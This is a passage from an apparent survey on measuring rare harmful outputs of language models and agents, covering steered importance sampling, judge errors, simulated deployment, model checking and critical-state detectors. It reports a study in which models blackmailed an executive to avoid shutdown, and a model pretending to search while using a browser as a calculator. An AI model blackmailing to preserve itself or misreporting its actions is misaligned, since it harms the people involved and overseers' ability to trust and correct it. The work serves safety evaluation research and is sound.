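The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure it with less compute. The paper first shows why one answer per query is not enough. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000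 of its answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The estimator uses importance sampling, with a less safe version of the model as the proposal. *Activation steering* creates this version by shifting the numbers passed between the model's layers in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. Strong steering produces harmful answers more often, but it also produces answers the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the importance weights very uneven.

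Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. The proposal mixes in some of the original model's probabilities at each step, and after a set number of tokens it switches to the original model, so every later factor in the weight is 1. Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for all of them.

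Mixing at each step resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture but protects much less against large weights. Drawing half of all complete answers from the original model would keep every weight at or below 2. When half of the probability at each step comes from the original model, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the weight can reach 1,024 after ten tokens. An early handover is therefore useful because it limits the number of these factors.

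With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000 answers. Across the experiments, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, with the largest reductions for the rarest behaviours. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions.

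The comparison with plain sampling becomes uninformative when harmful answers are very rare, which is about where the method would be most useful. If the true probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 plain samples contain no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, which removes many of the rarest cases and tends to make the plain estimates for the remaining ones too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for plain sampling to confirm.

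Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the worst paraphrase raised the estimate from about one in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

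The estimate for many inputs uses F(τ), the measured share of test queries whose probability of harm is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability of harm above τ is then 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the remaining 70% well. But this test is easy if the paraphrases were split individually, because almost every request would then have versions in both sets.

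### Checking estimates below one in a million

Yang and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses an altered copy of a language model as a proposal. It has passed checks at far lower probabilities. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%, so they chose events whose probability they could calculate another way.

In the main experiment, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues add up the probabilities that the model assigns to that token at each step of an ordinary run, stopping if the token appears. The average of this sum over many runs is exactly the probability that the token appears, and even runs without the token contribute to it. For the rarest events, the resulting reference values were accurate to about 1%.

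For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Yang and colleagues also train a new copy for each event, which took another 38,400 runs, so the method is a poor choice when events are common. When the event was three particular words appearing in a given order, the method used more total computation than plain sampling at a probability of one in 10,000, about the same at one in 33,000, and 35 times less at one in 800,000.

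This is good evidence that the estimator works, but not yet that it works for harmful acts. The models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both tiny by current standards. The events were words, combinations of words, and profanity scored by a simple classifier. No formula gives a reference value for the probability of a destructive act by an agent.

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to find the steering direction and tune the proposal, and these may be impossible to get for an act nobody has seen the model commit. Yang and colleagues need only a signal that tends to rise with the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important files, they suggest using the probability of issuing a delete command. This signal would include many harmless deletions but still cover every harmful one. A signal that misses some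 routes to the harm is more dangerous than one that includes harmless acts, because the copy may then hardly ever take those routes.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

Both kinds of estimate depend on a judge to label outputs. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million outputs, it would flag 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The measured rate would be about one in 1,000, a thousand times the true rate, and fewer than one in 1,000 flagged outputs would be harmful.

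Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows their rate very precisely. To measure a 0.1% false-alarm rate well enough to recover the true rate of harm to within 10%, the tester would need about 100 billion outputs already known to be harmless. Having people or a stricter judge recheck the 10,000 flagged outputs is far easier. Missed harm affects the total less, lowering it here by only 10%. But if the judge always misses one kind of harm, such as well-disguised deception, the estimate for that kind is zero.

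Importance sampling is still vulnerable to the judge's errors, but in a different way. Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is one in a million, and half of the proposal's outputs are harmful. Each harmful output then has a weight of 2 in a million, while each harmless output has a weight of about 2. With 1,000 samples and a perfect judge, the estimate is one in a million. If the judge wrongly flags a single harmless output, the estimate jumps to about one in 500. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 500 harmless outputs, there is a 39% chance of at least one such error. To catch these errors, the tester only has to recheck the flagged outputs with the largest weights.

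Judge error could also have inflated the finding that 74% of requests eventually produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if no answer were harmful. The actual judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000. The rate could still be higher for a model that phrases its refusals differently. Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

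### What long agent runs add

An agent that works for hours may take 1,000 actions in one run. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being destructive, about one run in 1,000 will include a destructive action, or about 1,000 runs in a million. A risk that seems negligible for a single answer can therefore be unacceptable for an agent.

This calculation spreads the risk evenly across the decisions in a run. If most of the risk comes from one decision per run, a tester can start runs at that decision, as with the delivery robot at the crossing.

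Judging also gets harder as runs get longer. If the judge examines each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will flag about 63% of safe runs that are 1,000 actions long.

The agent's surroundings also respond to what it does. A command may fail, a file may be missing, or a user may object, and each response changes what the agent does next, so the tester can't multiply the risk of one action by the number of actions. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by simulating the user, but they have not tested this. The probabilities of the user's replies would cancel from the weights, as the simulator's did for Corso and colleagues. That would leave a product over everything the model writes, which could have hundreds of thousands of factors in a long run. One way to keep the product stable would be to follow the driving tests and use the altered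 model only at the few decisions where harm is possible.

A test environment can be unrealistic even when its probabilities cancel out of the weights. OpenAI researchers worked on this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), using about 120,000 coding-agent runs by the company's employees. They can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. That model has access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

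A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism by comparing a real continuation of each run with a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% is what guessing would give. Because the simulator also used GPT-5.4, the judge may have missed some of the simulator's errors. Stronger evidence comes from rerunning GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment, which produced rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real runs.

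### Constructed scenarios give conditional rates

Another way to study rare decisions is to write a scenario that leads straight to one. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, did this with 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email for a fictional company and reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

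There is no contradiction between those findings. The scenario's contribution to the rate in real use is

frequency of the scenario × probability of the act in that scenario.

A 96% blackmail rate adds about one case per 10 million runs if one run in 10 million puts a model in such a position, and about one per 10,000 if one run in 10,000 does. Anthropic's experiment measures only how often models blackmail once in that position, so it gives no deployment rate. The delivery robot's tester could multiply the two rates to get a crash rate because the tester also knew how often crossings occurred.

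If a newer model never resorts to blackmail in 100 runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on its blackmail rate in that scenario. A rate near that bound could still be far too high if similar situations are common.

It is also unclear which situations the frequency should cover, because the exact emails in Anthropic's test will never occur again. A tester would have to define a family of similar situations, estimate how common it is, and average the model's behaviour over many versions of it. The paraphrasing results suggest that this average could be very different from the rate in any one version. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can change their behaviour.

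Constructed scenarios can reveal that a model can make a harmful choice, which ordinary testing might never do. They also let researchers compare models under the same conditions, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many users will be harmed.

### The same model under different prompts

Newer work replaces the single scenario with an explicit distribution of inputs, but the resulting rates are still conditional on that distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. These failures waste computing power rather than hurt anyone. The prompts are randomly generated strings of 40 tokens using a smaller model's vocabulary.

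They reach rare outcomes in stages. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a tenth of the prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. They kept those prompts and varied them slightly to get more like them, accepting only variants that also passed 878 tokens. A tenth of this new set reached 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

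0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in the same number. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It does need a graded measure, such as length, because it selects on intermediate results between failure and success.

The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%, about 40 times the figure for Claude. The choice of prompts can affect the estimate as much as the choice of model. Qwen3.8-27B produced highly repetitive output 5% of the time with prompts based on one small model's vocabulary, and 0.09% of the time with prompts based on another's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate rates in real use.

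The best estimator also depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a very small language model produce a chosen token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. A staged method like the one above, which works on the model's internal activations instead of its text, often did best when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. For a catastrophic act, a developer would presumably prefer an overestimate, and should not treat an estimate of zero as evidence of safety.

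### Testing on real conversations

Researchers can use real conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves in use, which constructed tests don't measure. For ordinary chat, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of past conversations with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. OpenAI now uses the method in its pre-release safety review, according to its announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

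Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the rates observed after three releases in the GPT-5 series, and most were within a factor of 2 to 5. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test on deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the usual test did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This supports the view that rates measured on difficult prompts are poor predictors of rates in ordinary use.

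For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

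The same grader scored both the predictions and the real conversations, so agreement between them shows that the simulation can predict what the grader will flag. The comparison can't detect mistakes the grader makes in both.

The method also doesn't reliably catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. A developer would first have to work out which conversations are risky.

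## Can testing only the most important states prove a policy safe?

Every estimate so far relies on samples, so a tester can miss a kind of failure that no sample contains. A tester can avoid this problem with a complete model of the task, which lists every state, the actions available in it, and the probability of each possible next state. *Model checking* software can then calculate how likely a policy is to stay safe starting from any state, without simulating any runs.

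Software that proves a policy safe normally needs the policy's action in every state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tester can often get the same proof by querying the policy in a small share of states. The method is for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

### Best and worst cases for untested decisions

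The tester first sets a safety standard, such as a 95% chance of never hitting anything. The method then repeats these steps:

1. For every state, compute an *optimistic estimate*, the probability of staying safe if every untested decision is the best possible, and a *pessimistic estimate*, the same probability if every untested decision is the worst possible.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the standard, and as unsafe if its optimistic estimate falls short.
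3. Rank the states by importance.
4. Ask the policy for its action in the top-ranked states, and delete the actions it didn't choose from the model.

The importance of a state is

rank(s) = max e_opt(s, a) − min e_opt(s, a), taken over all actions a,

where e_opt(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after taking action a in state s. This is the gap between the best and worst actions again, computed from the model and with the probability of staying safe in place of reward.

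The guarantee follows from the way the two estimates are defined. The real policy makes some decision in each untested state, and its decisions can't be worse than the worst possible ones or better than the best. Therefore

e_pes(s) ≤ real probability of staying safe ≤ e_opt(s).

If the pessimistic estimate for a state is 97% and the standard is 95%, the policy meets the standard from that state, whatever it does in the untested states. Each test either narrows the gap between the two estimates or leaves it unchanged. The estimates become equal once the tester has tested every state, so the process always ends, usually much earlier than that.

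### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot makes up to three decisions on a trip, and the standard is a 95% chance of arriving undamaged.

- At the depot, turning left leads to a junction. Turning right leads to the junction half the time and straight to the customer otherwise.
- At the junction, the robot can take a footbridge, where it falls 2% of the time, or a road to the rail crossing.
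- At the crossing, waiting is always safe, and going is safe 60% of the time.

Before the first query, the estimates are:

| State | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| Junction | 100% | 60% | 0.02 |
| Crossing | 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

The depot has an importance of zero because the robot can still be perfectly safe after either turn. At the junction, the bridge is 98% safe and the road is 100% safe if the robot then waits, so the difference is 0.02.

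The tester first queries the policy at the crossing. If the policy waits there, the worst remaining decision is to take the bridge, and the pessimistic estimate rises to 100% at the crossing and 98% at the junction and depot. All three states then meet the standard after one query.

If the policy goes instead, the crossing fails the test with only 60%. The junction then becomes much more important, because the road now gives 60% while the bridge still gives 98%, so the tester queries the policy there next. A policy that takes the bridge is safe when it starts from the depot, because it never reaches the crossing, where it would be dangerous. A policy that takes the road fails at the junction. The tester can also fail it at the depot without another query, because even the better turn there gives only 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%.

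A bad decision raises the importance of the states that lead to it, and the tester works backwards until the policy starts avoiding the danger.

Pranger and colleagues call this choice of test cases optimal because it always tests the states most critical for safety at that point, but it doesn't always take the fewest queries. If the policy takes the bridge but would go at the crossing, a tester who asked about the junction first would prove trips from the depot safe with one query instead of two.

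### How few queries did it take?

The smallest safety test used a 7-by-7 grid with a goal, some lava and slippery tiles around the lava. The agent can face four ways in each cell, which makes 196 states. A state counted as safe only if the policy had a 100% chance of avoiding the lava from there. For a policy trained from a single starting position, Pranger and colleagues classified every state after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When queries were chosen at random, the same model-checking method needed to query almost every state.

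A second policy, trained from random starting positions, was safe wherever safety was possible. This fits the idea that varied starting positions help, although the comparison covers only two policies.

Next they tested policies for flying a drone to a goal without hitting buildings, in a model with 25,517 states and random wind. Other researchers had designed these policies specifically to be safe. The table shows how many states failed the 95% standard where a better policy would have passed.

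| Wind setting | Avoidable unsafe states | Time with ranking | Time with random queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 s | 1,793 s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 s | 2,227 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 s | 2,570 s |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 s | 2,844 s |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 s | 4,016 s |

The ranking made the test almost seven times faster in light wind but less than twice as fast in the strongest wind.

They also ran the drone from random states without using the model, and found 613 failures with 50,000 queries at the 0.75 setting. Only 15 states at that setting had an avoidable problem, so most of the failures probably came from states where no policy could meet the standard, or from unlucky gusts. A developer trying to fix the policy would learn much more from the 15 states.

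The method also works for testing performance. On a 426-state map of part of Barcelona, the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The method found several crossings where one policy took a wrong turn. Ranking the states saved no time in testing a second policy, which behaved perfectly.

### Clustering gives up the guarantee

The largest experiment tested a trained policy for the Atari game Skiing, in a model with about 2.2 million states. To reduce the number of tests, Pranger and colleagues grouped important states into clusters with similar positions, speeds and importance scores. They then ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each cluster. If any of these runs ended in a collision, they marked the whole cluster as unsafe. Otherwise, they marked the whole cluster as safe.

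With clusters averaging 25 states, testing one state in five cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, about as expected. The total time fell only from 127 minutes to 86, partly because the software still had to compute estimates for the whole model. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because one collision marked more states as unsafe, so the next round had a larger supposedly unsafe area to test around.

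A safe verdict for a cluster is an educated guess. If one state in a cluster of 25 is dangerous, testing five at random misses it 80% of the time. Even if five are dangerous, the test misses all of them 29% of the time. The method also assumes that the policy acts alike in similar states, an assumption that is least reliable for the unusual failures high-stakes testing is meant to find. For instance, a crossing with an illuminated advertisement beside the signal might well be grouped with ordinary crossings.

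### The proof is only as good as the model

Even without clustering, the guarantee applies only to the model. Suppose the real delivery robot stops too close to the track, so waiting is safe only 90% of the time. The proof that every trip is at least 98% safe still holds for the model, but the robot fails that standard at the crossing.

One remedy is to learn the model from data and allow for uncertainty. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each unknown probability with a confidence interval, and the model checker assumes the worst values in each interval. In the paper's simulation, an agent must reach a point whose position it can only estimate. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded every time.

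Peper and colleagues then added a constant error to the agent's position estimates. They tested ten such errors, and the success rate was below the supposed guarantee every time, falling from 50.5% with the smallest error to 2.5% with the largest. They had anticipated this problem and designed a check that uses new data to estimate the probability that the model still applies. That probability was 65% to 78% under the original conditions and 0% under all ten changed ones.

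The separation is clear, but they left out smaller errors because they couldn't tell whether the model still covered them. The check also reports the median across states, so it could look reassuring even if the model were wrong at a few critical ones. Their theorem uses the worst state instead, which is safer but gives very low confidence where data are scarce.

Scarce data are a serious problem for rare failures, because the 3/n rule applies to every action whose crash rate the model must bound. Learning the model therefore brings back much of the sampling problem. But the data describe the environment, so a developer can often reuse them after retraining the policy.

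Nobody seems to have directly extended Pranger and colleagues' method to learned models by late 2026, but related work provides some of the parts. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* groups observations from continuous tasks into a manageable number of states and estimates the probabilities of moving between them, giving a model that can be used to test agents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns models during training that give a range for each transition probability, and uses them to restrict unsafe actions. Assuming the worst values in those ranges did not always produce a safer policy.

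Sensors are another source of error. Testing the policy once per state assumes that a state always produces the same input, but a camera image of the same crossing changes with the light. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools that can prove a network never picks a forbidden action for any input within a set range. These tools need no model of the environment, but they check only one decision at a time. A tester could use them to check a range of inputs for each top-ranked state instead of a single input.

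### Policies that choose at random

A stochastic policy may wait at the crossing one time and go the next, so deleting every action except the one it chose would give the wrong model. The tester could instead keep all the actions and weight their outcomes by the policy's probabilities. If the robot waits 99% of the time and goes 1%, its chance of staying safe at the crossing is 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 60% = 99.6%.

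Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, verify stochastic policies but don't rank states by importance. Pranger and colleagues list stochastic policies as future work. Extending their method to these policies looks fairly simple if the tester can read the action probabilities directly. A tester who can only watch the policy act would need many queries per state and would again have trouble ruling out a rare mistake.

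### The cost of covering every state

Even when the method asks fewer questions, each round still recomputes the estimates for every state in the model, and the number of states grows quickly as the problem gets larger. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The taxi model has 93 states on a 3-by-3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10-by-10 grid and about 10 million on a 100-by-100 grid.

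A coarser model takes less computation but can make the guarantee useless. In one comparison by Peper and colleagues, dividing the area into tiles half as wide raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%.

Schmidt and colleagues merge states that meet or violate a safety requirement for the same reasons. In one version, an imaginary opponent chooses which of the merged states the agent is really in. The true value always lies between the resulting lower and upper bounds, a guarantee that Pranger and colleagues' clusters don't provide. However, the bounds are for the best possible policy, so a tester would have to adapt them to a particular trained policy. The method also has to analyse the full model before shrinking it, although the patterns it finds in small models often carry over to larger ones.

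Skipping unimportant states would save far more time with language models than it did in the drone test, because each query to a language model is slow. All the drone queries together took about 0.02 seconds. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) asked five small open models for an action in every state each could reach in three simple tasks. One model that reasons before answering took over four hours to cover 17 states, and timed out after five hours on another task.

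In one of the tasks, the agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. Four of the models had at least a 96% chance of falling in, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four of the 16 squares and so never got to the goal. A useless policy can therefore be proved safe, unless the tester also requires it to finish the task.

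These proofs also depend on fixing the models' random choices and showing the models only the current state. A working agent usually sees its whole history, so each history would count as a separate state. The largest model that Gross and colleagues checked had 691 states.

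## How reliably can critical states be identified ahead of time?

Developers with an exact model of the task can compute which states matter most. Most have no such model and rely on a detector, usually a score with a threshold, to flag critical states. A detector can miss critical states, which lowers its recall, or flag ordinary ones, which lowers its precision. When critical states are rare, a detector can classify 99% of states correctly and still have very low precision.

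### A thousand false alarms per crossing

Suppose a detector for the delivery robot flags 99% of rail crossings and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary steps. On average, 100,000 steps include one crossing, and the detector flags about 1,000 of the other 99,999 steps. It therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms for each crossing it flags, and its precision is

0.99 × 1 / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.1%.

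Raising recall to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A tester may still find the detector very useful. The detector flags about 1% of steps, and these include 99% of the crossings, so starting tests from flagged states makes crossings about 99 times more common. The tester should also draw some cases from unflagged states, because the robot may also mishandle the crossings the detector misses.

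The robot errs at 1% of crossings and loses a million points each time, so a human supervisor who prevents every error at flagged crossings saves an average of 9,900 points per crossing. Responding to 1,000 false alarms per crossing is worthwhile if each response loses less than about 10 points. High stakes can therefore justify low precision, but only about one alarm in 100,000 would lead the supervisor to prevent a crash, and few people would stay attentive through the rest. An automatic response, such as slowing down, seems more suitable.

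### Detectors trained on accidents

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tried to achieve high recall and high precision on data with more than 10,000 ordinary samples per accident. They train a detector in three stages:

1. A network learns to score accident samples above ordinary ones, and a threshold discards the samples that look clearly safe.
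2. A classifier learns to separate accidents from the ordinary samples that remain. One branch trains on equal numbers of each, and the other on random samples.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the classifier's last layers, using only runs that contain an accident.

They tested it on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker. The figures in the last column below apply if the detector runs on data as unbalanced as its training set, which had 12,600 ordinary samples per accident for the lander and 15,600 for the walker.

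| Task | Accidents flagged | Ordinary samples wrongly flagged | False alarms per accident flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lander, after stage 1 | 99.27% | 4.98% | 630 |
| Lander, after stage 2 | 99.13% | 1.59% | 200 |
| Lander, after stage 3 | 99.18% | 0.94% | 120 |
| Walker, after stage 3 | 93.09% | 8.34% | 1,400 |

The later stages cut the lander's false alarms by a factor of five with almost no loss of recall, but more than 99% of its alarms would still be false. A stricter threshold would improve precision but lower recall.

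Bai and colleagues label only the step where the accident occurs as positive and the earlier steps of the same run as negative. High recall on this test therefore doesn't show that the detector warns early enough for anyone to act.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, try to predict earlier in a run that it will end in a safety violation. Their method groups states in which the agent has nearly the same Q-values and records which groups the run has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation. The alarm goes off when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this estimate passes 50%. They tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks:

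| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average share of steps left at the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

The first two results are excellent, but on the highway the detector missed a third of the collisions, and its alarms came on average only about three steps before a crash.

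Precision was high in the first two tasks partly because violations were common, at 10% and 13% of runs. If only one run in 100,000 were unsafe, the cart detector would raise about 1,200 false alarms per violation at its current false-alarm rate. Training data would also be hard to get. Zolfagharian and colleagues used 215 to 279 unsafe runs per task, and at that failure rate an agent would need more than 20 million runs to produce as many. A developer could perhaps use failures from weaker versions of the agent, as Uesato and colleagues did.

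Both detectors predict failure, so they can give a high score to a state where nothing the agent does will help. They don't show which decision made the failure likely.

### Checking a quick score against replays

Testing whether a score identifies important decisions requires a separate measure of each decision's importance. Earlier studies mostly disturbed the agent at the moments the score ranked highest and measured how much reward the agent lost. Grushin and colleagues point out that this method exposes scores that flag harmless moments but tends to overlook critical states with low scores, because researchers don't disturb the agent there.

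One study compares a quick score with the true criticality described earlier, the average loss from n random actions in a row. The quick score is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values, or between its highest and lowest log probabilities if it has no Q-values. The study covers the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game, with agents trained by the APE-X and A3C algorithms.

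For each game and agent, they measured true criticality at 1,000 moments, with n between 1 and 32. They picked half of these moments at random and spread the other half across the range of quick scores, because high scores are rare in ordinary play. They then turned the quick score into a safety margin:

1. Remove the 5% of moments with the highest quick scores, where the data are sparse and noisy.
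2. For each n and each quick score, estimate a limit that the true criticality stays below 95% of the time.
3. Raise the limit where necessary so that it never falls as the quick score rises.
4. Choose a tolerable loss. The safety margin is the largest tested n for which the limit, at that n and every smaller one, stays within the tolerance.

For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action had little effect unless the quick score was above 5, while 16 random actions had a noticeable effect even at a score of 1.

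Grushin and colleagues fitted the limits on 760 moments and tested them on 200 others. Across the 24 combinations of game, agent and n, the true criticality stayed within the limit in 93% to 100% of cases. That is close to the intended 95%, given the small test sets.

However, a 95% limit is weak protection against rare disasters. If one state in 100,000 is a rail crossing, the limit can be wrong at every crossing and still hold in nearly all states. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) suggests that users could choose a 99% limit where missed danger is a concern, but this has the same weakness. Removing the highest scores before fitting also leaves the limits untested for some of the states most likely to be critical.

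In Pong, the quick score was only weakly related to true criticality. The A3C agent won nearly every point, but its action probabilities seemed to understate the importance of moments with quick scores between 4 and 8, so true criticality did not rise steadily with the score. An agent can therefore play well and still produce unreliable quick scores. The limits allow for such errors by shrinking the margins, which makes some safe moments look dangerous.

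With the APE-X agent in Pong, 16 random actions sometimes did more harm than 32. The agent could keep playing badly after the random actions ended and lose a second point.

### How many losses did the score catch?

Grushin and colleagues also checked whether safety margins shrink before an agent loses its ship in Beamrider. This matters because true criticality can be low where the policy itself is bad, while the quick score may still be high. With a tolerance of 1 unit of reward, the margins over 100 games were:

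| Agent | Average over the game | Four steps before destruction | One step before destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The APE-X agent's margin was almost normal four steps before it lost, so it gave very little warning.

For the A3C agent, 47% of losses came just after a moment that the quick score ranked in the riskiest 5%, about nine times the share expected by chance. For the APE-X agent, the figure was only 22%. Most losses for both agents therefore came after moments outside the top 5%.

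Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This estimate is a best case because it assumes that a supervisor could still save the ship one step before its destruction, which the researchers didn't test. The supervisor would also have to check 100 decisions in a 2,000-step game.

### Scores can fade as training continues

A state can also stop looking critical as the agent learns. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues tracked the variance of Q-values across actions while training agents that had to pass through a narrow gap between cliffs in a maze (*The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

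Five agents took random actions at a rate that fell on a fixed schedule. For another five, the rate fell only when average reward reached a new high, and otherwise rose. Both groups ended with about the same reward and visited the gap about equally often (roughly 5,700 and 6,000 times). The gap's score was high early in training and then fell under the fixed schedule, but the gap still stood out at the end under the adaptive one.

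In a highway simulator, scores for four hand-made dangerous scenes also generally rose during the first 1,000 episodes with the fixed schedule and then fell, while reward kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, scores fell in only one of the four scenes.

On the highway, the decline may be partly correct, because a better driver can recover from more mistakes. That can't explain the decline in the maze, where a step off the cliff ends the run however skilled the agent is. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that the agents lacked varied experience of the critical states. Agents may also stop collecting evidence of a mistake's consequences once they no longer make it. A developer could guard against this by saving the Q-values at several points in training and reviewing any state that scored high at any of those points.

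### Do people notice a missing critical state?

Huang and colleagues studied whether people could judge a policy better after seeing the states it treats as critical. In their first study, 72 people learned about a Pong policy. Most saw a set of positions presented as its critical states, and the rest were told only that it wins 95% of the time. Some sets were correct, while others omitted a critical position, included a harmless one, or showed the policy making a wrong move.

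People who saw the wrong move trusted the policy significantly less. Those whose set omitted a critical position trusted it about as much as people who saw the correct set. They took control somewhat more often, but the evidence for this was weak.

In the second study, 60 people assessed two simulated driving policies. The policies crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the second had trained for less time and failed in a few simple situations. For each policy, participants saw ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states took control from the second policy significantly more often than from the first.

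People can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen states than from watching the policy drive for a minute. But neither study measured what share of the critical states its selection method found. The second study's method relied on the policies' own Q-values, so it would have missed any critical state that those values wrongly marked as harmless. The Pong results suggest that many people would not notice the omission.

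### Predicting failure is not enough to prevent it

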